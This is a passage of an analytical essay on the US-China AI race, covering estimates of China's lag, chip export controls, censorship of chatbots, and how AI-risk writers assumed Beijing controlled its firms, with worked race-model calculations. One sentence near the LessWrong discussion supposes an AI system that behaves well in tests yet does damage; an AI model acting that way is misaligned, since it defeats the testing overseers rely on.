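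Ding told Asterisk that Chinese laboratories followed instead of leading because the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent had to meet targets for making money, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind could spend years on experiments. The Chinese laboratories could justify a large language model only after someone else had shown that it worked. He also found nothing in the 26 models like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using people's judgements to improve a model's answers, though he said he might have missed later work.

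If Ding is right, commercial pressure was holding the companies back, and no ministry had relieved them of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Beijing Academy, a non-profit openly trying to build artificial general intelligence, also followed the Americans. The academy was under other pressures. In 2022 its 200-page survey of research on large models turned out to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. Chinese journalists suspected that senior researchers had left the writing to students, some with as little as a week to do it.

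### "Years, not months"

In June 2023 Ding and Xiao, with Helen Toner of CSET, made a broader version of this argument in Foreign Affairs. Sam Altman had just warned the US Senate that regulating AI might slow American companies enough for China to move ahead. The three thought this fear was overblown, and wrote that in large language models "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors". Ding (2023) repeated that sentence to the Senate's intelligence committee in September, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*.

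They gave several reasons. Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years or more. Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adapted work published abroad, so they would probably slow down if the leading foreign laboratories did. China could not make the most advanced chips, its censorship was a poor fit for chatbots, and a weak economy was driving start-ups overseas. Baidu had shown only recorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, and early users were unimpressed.

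The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower* reports that in March 2023 China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, acknowledged that China "must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's. He was responsible for the country's progress in science and had reason to say something more encouraging, so his admission is good evidence that China was behind.

Two or three years nevertheless looks too long, even for 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many tests and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The researchers who spoke to Toner, Xiao and Ding may have been thinking of how well models worked in practice, which tests can overstate. Ding's estimate of one and a half to two years holds up better, because it concerned the earlier contest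 to match GPT-3.

The comparison with cycling suggests that regulation in America would slow China as well, which was the point that mattered to Congress, but it gives little reason to expect China to remain years behind. Riding in a slipstream is easier than leading, and a rider who does it can stay very close. China's dependence on foreign research was mainly a reason to expect it not to overtake America.

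### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding also thought most people were measuring the wrong thing. Schmidt's commission had supported its warnings about China with counts of leading research papers and investment in start-ups, which measure what Ding calls innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new advances. He argued that economic power depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. The United States invented comparatively little in the late nineteenth century but was very good at using European advances in its factories. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists after the Second World War but struggled to get their work into ordinary industry.

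To compare the two abilities, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion groups. The innovation group included research spending by a country's top three companies, and the diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. The table also gives several of his other indicators.

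| Indicator | China | United States | Year of data or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank for innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average world rank for diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–2021 |
| Share of firms using cloud computing | Less than half the US rate | Over 85 per cent | 2018 |
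| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 83rd | 16th | 2017 |

The difference has a lot to do with what a government can order. Ding told Asterisk that Beijing had been good at meeting targets for research spending because it could mandate the spending. It had been much less successful at raising the general level of technical skill, which requires better vocational colleges and many competent engineers in unglamorous places. Officials can't easily make small factories capable of using language models.

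The argument has a serious weakness as a forecast for AI, because almost all the evidence predates chatbots. The figures in the table describe cloud computing, general internet access and academic research between 2017 and 2021. Ding acknowledged that China had spread some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments, which he said consumers could adopt without much expertise. He expected AI to spread more like cloud computing and industrial robots, because a company needs engineers to adapt a model to its own work. But anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, so part of AI turned out to spread in the way that China was good at.

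Ding himself told the Senate that his argument concerned long-term economic growth and had less bearing on military power, prestige or control of supply chains. A country could be slow to put AI into its factories and still build the world's most capable model, the outcome that worried most race analysts.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding accepted that some Chinese models had improved enough to beat their strongest Western competitors on certain tests. But he maintained that businesses were slow to adopt them, citing a Chinese report that many companies did not really use large models, partly because adapting them cost too much. He added that the problem was not unique to China. In a 2024 survey of six countries, only 7 per cent of American and 1 per cent of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT every day. The survey did not include China, so it cannot show whether adoption was slower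 there.

Later evidence is mixed. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported in *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had 155 million weekly users. But three researchers who attended China's main AI conference in July 2026 heard that general assistants earned little money in China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories increasingly depended on foreign customers for growth. That fits Ding's doubts about Chinese businesses, although fierce price competition could produce the same result.

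### Would censorship cripple the chatbots?

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI. *China's response to ChatGPT* (2023), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, summarised them as requiring government security reviews and consistency with the official ideology. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the draft also required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in everything that went into a model or came out of it. No developer could have complied, because language models learn from enormous amounts of unchecked text.

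Censoring a chatbot is harder than deleting articles from a website, because a chatbot writes something new for each user and even its developers don't fully understand how it arrives at an answer. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that the available methods of restraining a model were crude, so a company that made its chatbot politically safer would also make it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine would bring to mind 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

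Ding was more careful in the Asterisk interview, where he predicted that the government would soften the draft, as it had earlier rules on data. He thought censorship would remain a heavy burden, because companies would have to check a model's answers again after it produced them. He therefore expected companies to focus on products for businesses, which attract less political attention than public chatbots.

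He was right about the draft. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The Carnegie Endowment found many of the scholars' suggestions in that July's final version, whose second signatory was the state planning agency, which is responsible for economic growth. Technical bodies linked to the Cyberspace Administration then wrote detailed standards, which were still burdensome but made the requirements clearer to developers. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which reflected the new mood.

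But companies kept developing public chatbots. The list of approved models grew from the first eight in August 2023 to 117, according to MERICS. The products also became popular, with Doubao drawing a large audience.

MERICS blames heavy regulation for the late start of Chinese chatbots, and a company that must censor its chatbot's answers has a screening expense that OpenAI does not. But censorship is a poor explanation for the technical lag, since Chinese models were already behind before these rules existed. A ban on discussing Xi Jinping is also unlikely to do much harm to a model's ability to write software or solve equations, which is a large part of what the usual tests measure.

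The Cyberspace Administration could keep any chatbot from the public until it was satisfied, and it still can. But when ChatGPT made the leadership worry about falling behind, the regulator dropped a standard that would have stopped nearly every company. Beijing wanted the products too, so the companies did not have to defy it to get this result.

### The record since 2023

China's leaders seemed as surprised as anyone when DeepSeek's R1 reached the frontier in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Gul (2026) notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped a trillion dollars off American technology shares. Gul counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

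The state's interest in DeepSeek grew after the company succeeded, and Beijing seems not to have chosen it beforehand. By July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek was partly state-owned, and its valuation rested partly on the expectation of government support. Other start-ups were resisting investment offers from central and local governments because state ownership could hurt them abroad.

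Chinese developers did best with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was behind the leading American models, but it also saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier. In July 2026 CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Chinese models accounted for about 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year, according to a report cited by Huxiu from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Downloads measure popularity more than ability, and some of the most popular Chinese models are small enough to run on a home computer.

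This was a change from 2023, when Ding said that Chinese companies could not yet use open development to spread AI faster. The companies seem to have made the change themselves. Laboratory heads told Graylin that openness was a business decision and that nobody in government had pressed them to abandon it. However, news reports that month said officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models.

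Measurements of the overall gap vary widely. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. Others compare test scores rather than measuring the gap in time. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives one from analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) has the most recent figure, though China Daily is a state newspaper.

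| Period | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Chinese models and GPT-3 | 18 to 24 months | Ding |
| 2023 onwards | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
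| April 2026 (published) | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7 per cent | Caixin Global |
| June 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 6 per cent | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| October 2026 (published) | Best Chinese and American models | Around 3 per cent | China Daily |

The percentages are hard to interpret because two models can get nearly the same marks on an easy test, while one may still fail at a long job that the other finishes. Huxiu's article, for example, describes Chinese models as close to level in Chinese conversation and reading documents but less reliable when they have to work for hours with many tools, and predicts that this weakness will last another one or two years. Lags measured in months are easier to understand, and most of the recent ones are between four and eight months.

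Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the task. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up". But K3 was far behind American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder. That result is uncertain because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation based it on a single set of 41 tasks.

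American officials attribute some of China's progress to "distilling", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology. If the accusation is true, Chinese laboratories still trailed American ones in 2026 and benefited from their work, but the gap was much smaller than "years, not months" had led people to expect.

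The sceptics' claims about 2023 have held up better than the conclusions many readers drew from them. Chinese language models were behind in 2023 and relied on Nvidia, and foreigners had exaggerated the significance of WuDao 2.0. Ding also told the Senate that America's lead "should endure". So far it has, with an American model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index throughout the period it covered. Toner, Xiao and Ding had also written that Chinese AI's prospects might yet improve.

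Readers were wrong if they treated the lag as a fixed feature of the Chinese system, as some scholars had encouraged them to do. In 2020 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford argued that China looked less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had once looked in computers. A lead can last and still shrink from two years to seven months, and its size matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether America can risk slowing down. Congress could regulate without much thought of China if the lead were two or three years, but if it is seven months, the case for regulation depends more on the claim that Chinese laboratories would slow down too. That claim becomes weaker as they do more research of their own.

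### What the chip controls did

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but the restrictions made little difference at first. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Because many Chinese companies still had good American chips, DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weak evidence that they could manage without them.

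The shortage was worse by 2026. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so Chinese laboratories still trained their leading models mostly on Nvidia hardware abroad. Huawei was trying to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one machine. This works for training models, but it is expensive, and it does less to reduce the cost of answering users' questions.

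Graylin concluded that the controls had hindered Chinese laboratories, which had not cleanly evaded them at the frontier. But Graylin also found that the laboratories had changed how they worked in ways that would probably last, so tightening the rules further would achieve less. Supporters of the controls reply that the aim was always delay. Projections in Congress suggest that China will not make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 until 2028.

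Washington's restriction on overseas data centres in November 2026 targeted the most important of these workarounds. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and named the American campaign against distillation as another cause. Nine months would be slightly more than the gap CAISI measured in April, and less than half the shortest estimate that Chinese researchers gave Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023.

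## How did writers on AI risk build Beijing's control into their arguments?

Before 2024, writers on the dangers of advanced AI said little about Chinese companies. They mostly asked whether AI could escape human control and whether competition would make its developers careless. But three of their common arguments depended on what Beijing could make its firms do.

| Argument | What Beijing would have to do | Power |
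|---|---|---|
| China will not stop, so we cannot | Get its firms to pursue advanced AI, even if American firms stopped | Direct |
| Beijing could halt its firms, so a treaty is possible | Make every serious developer in China comply | Stop |
| Beijing would seize a leading project | Obtain a firm's system, and keep it working | Take |

Opponents of slowing down AI and supporters of a treaty reached opposite conclusions, but both usually assumed that the Chinese government decided what the country's developers did.

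### Seizing a leading project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience. Bostrom wrote about governments in general, and expected them to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote nothing specific about Beijing's hold over private companies. The book's index has no entry for China, though the book mentions the country as an early maker of silk and porcelain, and in a table of when countries acquired nuclear weapons and rockets.

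Bostrom thought governments might have trouble noticing a project to build superintelligence. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking for one, and they might not understand what they found. Checking the real purpose of suspicious software would take so many skilled people that an agency could examine only a few projects closely. Political leaders might also ignore sound advice from the agencies. He noted that the Manhattan Project began only after several physicists made an extraordinary effort to get President Roosevelt's attention. Still, he thought that if prestigious scientists came to believe superintelligence was close, the agencies would probably start watching for it, and a project making enough progress could then be "promptly nationalized".

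Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quoted this passage and called it politically naive, partly because Bostrom assumed that technology firms were not already tied to national security. The criticism is fair, but such ties would, if anything, make seizure more likely. Bostrom also failed to ask what a government would have after it nationalised a laboratory. Officials who took over the imaginary company Lanting would have its models at once, but would still depend on its engineers for better ones.

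Whether a government would need the power to direct AI developers, or only to seize their systems, depends on how quickly AI improves. If a system near the threshold could make itself far more capable within weeks, a government that seized it might hardly need the engineers. If progress remained slow and difficult, the government would also need to direct their work. In *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assumed that improving AI would be easy, which was not obvious. The same notes listed a topic that still needed research: how likely governments were to monitor, shut down or nationalise serious projects.

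Bostrom's historical examples also made state control look natural. Governments ran the leading programmes in all six technology races he compared, including those for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the first satellite. He distinguished the people who build a system from those who control whether, how and when it is built, but he illustrated this with the Manhattan Project, where the engineers already worked for the American military.

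### "China will not stop"

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, tried to persuade people worried about AI to consider slowing it down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collected the objections she had heard. One, from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that a campaign for slower AI would mostly slow the United States, leaving the outcome to whoever was building AI elsewhere. In Grace's wording, the worry was that if America slowed down, "China or Facebook or someone less cautious" would take over the world.

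The question treats a country and a company as the same kind of competitor, and the less cautious rival was often American. In passages that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five other developers to be capable of it within two years of the first. If he was right, restraint by a few companies would fail whether or not Beijing controlled its AI firms.

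Grace replied with simple games. In her arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each player should therefore build, whatever the other does. She then supposed that building by either player has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10. The table gives one player's average result.

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
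|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If the other builds, building loses 6 while holding back loses 10, and if the other holds back, holding back is better by 1. This result depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it beats holding back only when *p* is below 45 per cent. When the other player builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* against −10 for holding back, so it is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Between those values, each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

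Grace used invented numbers, as she said, to show that a race is not always the right description. But her games have two players who each make one decision. If one player is China, "China holds back" means that Beijing has stopped every Chinese firm that might build, and "China builds" means that at least one of those firms has succeeded in building. Grace did not discuss whether Beijing could bring about either result.

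The argument that China will not stop has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, Chinese companies might carry on without any command from Beijing, simply because AI is profitable and their government lets them. In that case, a government with the power to stop them could still agree to do so. In the stronger one, Beijing would push its firms towards the most advanced AI even after American laboratories had stopped, when Chinese developers would have less foreign work to follow. This assumes that Beijing has the power to direct its firms, the power for which there is the least evidence.

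In forum debates, people often skipped this step. One user complained that someone answered almost every proposal for a pause with "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that nobody seriously challenged the claim. (AGI is AI about as capable as people.) The user saw reasons to doubt it, including China's trouble obtaining chips and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the Party. Some people who replied discussed China's character instead. One, who had taught at a Chinese university, thought China might be a better steward of the world's safety than America. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, thought its leaders talked about restraint because they had nothing to lose by it while they were behind.

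### A treaty that Beijing could keep

Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, came closest to asking about state control directly. In his research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), he asked what legal and other tools a state could use to control AI companies, and what difference it would make if the leading developer were a state or had a state's close support. Because this was an agenda, he left the questions for others to answer.

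His one question about Beijing's economic power was less neutral. He asked how large an advantage China had in channeling its economy, collecting and sharing citizens' data, and shutting out competitors, which assumes that China could do these things better than its rivals. That would have been a reasonable guess about shutting out competitors, since China had blocked Google and Facebook, but a weaker one about sharing data, which Chinese companies and even government agencies often withheld from one another.

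Dafoe also suggested six conditions that would make an international agreement on AI more likely. The parties would see a strong interest in agreeing, trust one another, and know what compliance means. Compliance would be easy to check, a betrayal would do limited damage, and the temptation to betray would be small. He thought AI looked unpromising on several of these. He did not list a government's ability to make its own companies comply, which may have seemed too obvious to include. That ability can't be assumed in AI research, where a government might sign in good faith and miss a violation inside one of its own firms.

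Grace argued that if America would accept limits and only feared that China would "barge ahead", China was well placed to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down. To keep such a promise, Beijing would need the power to stop its own firms. One example from her list of technologies that people had restrained suggests both the strength and the limits of that power. A scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos, and the authorities imprisoned him, but only after babies had been born from them. Such punishment may well deter others, but it would come too late if the first violation were a catastrophe.

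Grace, however, mainly hoped for restraint that didn't depend on governments. She thought people could hold back because they had reached similar conclusions or because a kind of work had become disreputable, as often happens without a treaty. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans would. If enough researchers and companies refused to build something dangerous, Beijing would not have to stop them. But researchers who objected would also need to be able to refuse an order from Beijing to build it.

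In April 2023 some Western readers took new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing might accept a treaty. Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer living in China, argued in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that they were misreading domestic regulation, since a country can regulate nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons. The writer thought it more likely that Beijing saw AI as a threat to stability at home, and that China wanted to win the race. A commenter replied that regulating nuclear power was at least some evidence of willingness to disarm.

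Hardly anyone in this dispute over Beijing's aims doubted its ability to carry them out. One commenter who had done business in China praised its leaders for following plans through over decades and for changing the country quickly once they had decided. The commenter cited the switch from paying rent with shoeboxes of banknotes to paying for almost everything electronically. But private companies, mainly Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant, built the payment systems, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such a change came from a government plan or from a product's popularity.

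### "The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist"

In June 2023, a writer using the name Eva_B published the most thorough attack on the idea of an AI race in an essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. Eva_B argued that China had neither the resources nor the wish to reach AGI by building ever larger language models, and that American companies should therefore stop using China to justify their speed.

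The essay's argument about resources concerned chips. Training a model like GPT-4 took many advanced processors, which China could not make and, after the American export controls of October 2022, could no longer freely buy. The Netherlands and Japan had joined the United States in restricting exports of the machines that make them. China had been trying to build its own chip industry since the 1990s, but two state programmes from that decade, Projects 908 and 909, produced just one lasting company, which by 2023 had about 3 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking and used technology from the mid-2000s. The essay predicted that China would fall further behind, but conceded in a note that the controls were not yet having much effect, because Chinese firms could still buy the H800, a chip Nvidia had adapted to the rules.

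The argument about what Beijing wanted concerned censorship. Nobody could reliably prevent a language model from saying something forbidden, so a powerful Chinese model would eventually mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. The author expected that Chinese models would stay weak, or that a strong one would cause a scandal and the government would shut it down. The Party preferred narrower systems that it could control, for surveillance and censorship.

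The author thought Beijing had nearly unlimited power to stop its firms but very little power to direct them. Chinese industrial policy "routinely fails" at its stated goals, the author argued, because its real purpose is to keep the Party in power. This was more careful than the usual picture of a government that commands everything, but the author wrongly assumed that Beijing would make full use of its power to stop firms. Beijing could ban every imperfect chatbot, but it could also decide that it wanted chatbots, and a few weeks later it dropped the strictest part of its draft rules.

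Several commenters immediately objected. One thought the essay read like a debater's brief. Another pointed out that China had 162 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, so it could compensate for poor chips by using more of them, and that it was publishing a great deal of research on language models despite its supposed lack of interest. This commenter agreed that America would win a race, but thought China would gladly proceed if America stopped. The essay's defenders replied that China had built most of those supercomputers before the export controls. Another commenter observed that a shortage that worsens over many years is reassuring only if AGI is many years away.

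Another commenter imagined Beijing building a vast AI training system by requiring people to lend it their computers' graphics chips, perhaps through the messaging app WeChat. Someone replied that the chance of volunteer computing ever matching the best laboratories was under 5 per cent. Projects like Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, work because each machine can do its share alone, but the processors that train a language model have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Even if Beijing could order every household to take part, the connections between them would be too slow.

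The other side of the AI risk debate also asked why anyone should fear disaster if a government would notice and shut down any model that misbehaved. The essay's answer worked for a chatbot that insulted the Party in public, but it did not cover a system that behaved well in tests or one that did its damage before anyone released it.

### The retrospective of 2025

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the essay's forecast look poor. Later that year, a LessWrong user who identified as a game theorist published *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, which accused the forum's members of having been confidently wrong in one direction and not admitting it. It listed old statements as evidence, including the 2023 essay and a remark by Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". The author thought many people had supported a pause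 in AI because they believed only Western laboratories mattered.

Leahy replied that he had made the remark on a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and that he had changed his mind as others joined. He compared himself to someone blamed for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. The comparison only partly works, because people who quoted such remarks in 2023 were usually deciding what to do over the following years.

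The journalist Garrison Lovely also objected to being on the list. He had written that a 793-page official American report contained no evidence for a commissioner's claim that China was "racing towards AGI", which is different from denying that it was. He added that DeepSeek still did not show that "China" was racing, just as OpenAI did not show that the American government was. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested that a government would have to gather large amounts of computing power into projects it owned or had under contract. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power station.

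The retrospective's author rejected this test, arguing that Chinese companies had caught up, and by some measures were winning, so it didn't matter whether a central plan lay behind their progress. That is reasonable if the only question is whether America has strong competitors, but the existence of a plan matters to anyone asking whether Beijing could speed up, merge or stop those competitors. A private company in Hangzhou could have produced a good model under a government that commands its firms or under one that was as surprised as everyone else. The retrospective itself said that China had advanced "despite (or perhaps because of)" its government's involvement.

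Another commenter agreed that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and that the openness of Chinese models had surprised those who expected a secret Manhattan Project. But the commenter said it did not follow that China would refuse to slow down if America did, and that the retrospective had offered no evidence for this. Others noted that China still lacked computing power, and that its companies might want useful AI without believing in AGI. The retrospective made a good case that the forum had underestimated Chinese firms, but it did not show that anyone had underestimated Beijing's control over them.

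### Counting the teams in a race

Long before these debates, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had published a mathematical model of an AI race. It does not mention China, but it can show how much depends on whether an analyst counts countries or companies. The model has four quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *s* is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
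- *μ* sets the range of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

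In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because laboratories know what resources they have but not how hard AI will be to build. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

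*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

Safety, *s*, cannot exceed 1, so it equals *μ*/(*ne*) or 1, whichever is smaller, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The formula applies only when there are at least two teams, because a team with no rival has no reason to cut safety. The table sets *μ* and *e* to 1. At those values, the last column is the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

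| Teams | Safety, capabilities unknown | Disaster, capabilities unknown | Disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 83% |

The model gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster for a race between two teams, the United States and China, and 80 per cent for a race between five competing companies. Treating China as a single player therefore makes the race look safer. People who pictured China that way usually found it alarming because they feared that China would win, whereas the model measures the danger that the winner, whoever it is, has been careless.

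### If Beijing merged, coordinated or licensed its firms

In a race between two American and two Chinese firms, with *μ* and *e* still at 1 and capabilities unknown, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If Beijing merges its two firms, three teams remain and the chance falls to 67 per cent. If Washington also merges its two, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

In the model, a merged team has the same range of capability as any other. A real one might do better, by pooling its engineers and chips, or worse, like Julong, the state-built company that Huawei overtook. Merging companies on paper is much easier than getting their staff to work well together. Having fewer teams can also increase the risk of disaster. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ*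 at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

Beijing might instead leave its firms separate and persuade them to stop minding which of them wins. The original model uses a single level of enmity, *e*, for everyone, but if both governments did this, *e* could be replaced by a firm's average enmity towards its rivals. Each of the four firms would have one friendly rival and two hostile ones, so its average enmity would be two-thirds. Safety would be 1/(4 × ⅔), or 0.375, and the chance of disaster would be 62.5 per cent. That is safer than four hostile firms but less safe than a merger on each side.

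Officials can summon the heads of Baidu and Alibaba to a meeting, but they can't easily make either company indifferent to losing its customers to the other. Trying to coordinate the firms by collecting and sharing progress reports might increase the danger, because in the model, teams cut more corners when they know they are close to one another in the race.

A licence need not change any of these numbers. China's approval system for chatbots, for example, covers only products offered to the public, so firms could keep competing in research against the same number of rivals and with the same precautions.

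A licence that actually enforced safety would have a very different effect. Suppose there is one team on each side and Beijing holds its own to complete safety. If the American team chooses safety *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its average result is *s* − *s*³/2. This is highest when *s* is about 0.82, so the American team also becomes more careful, up from 0.5, because it no longer has to keep up with a rival that neglects safety. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent.

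This is a much larger improvement than any of the mergers, and it requires only the power to stop. But the American team has to believe that the licence works inside laboratories it cannot see. Beijing would also have to accept a drop in its own team's chance of winning from a half to a third, which is a strong reason not to impose such a rule alone.

These results are limited by the model, which does not include a government. In a forum thread, *AI arms race*, a reader suggested to Stuart Armstrong that the model needed a regulator. Armstrong and colleagues listed other simplifications, including the single level of enmity and the lack of any gradual process leading to the result. The model also draws every team's capability from the same range, which would be wrong if export controls left every Chinese team short of chips.

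Brundage doubted the central assumption that safety always slows a team down. In *Superintelligence 28* he suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might have to be safe to be any good. A reader answered that it made more sense to concentrate on cases where companies' incentives were bad, since the others would not need attention. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it does not help estimate how dangerous the race is.

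The model also ends when one team wins, so it does not cover a government that waits for a private firm to succeed and then takes the system, as Bostrom expected governments to do. If Beijing did that, the firm's precautions during the race would determine only part of the risk, and the rest would depend on what officials or the army did with the system afterwards.
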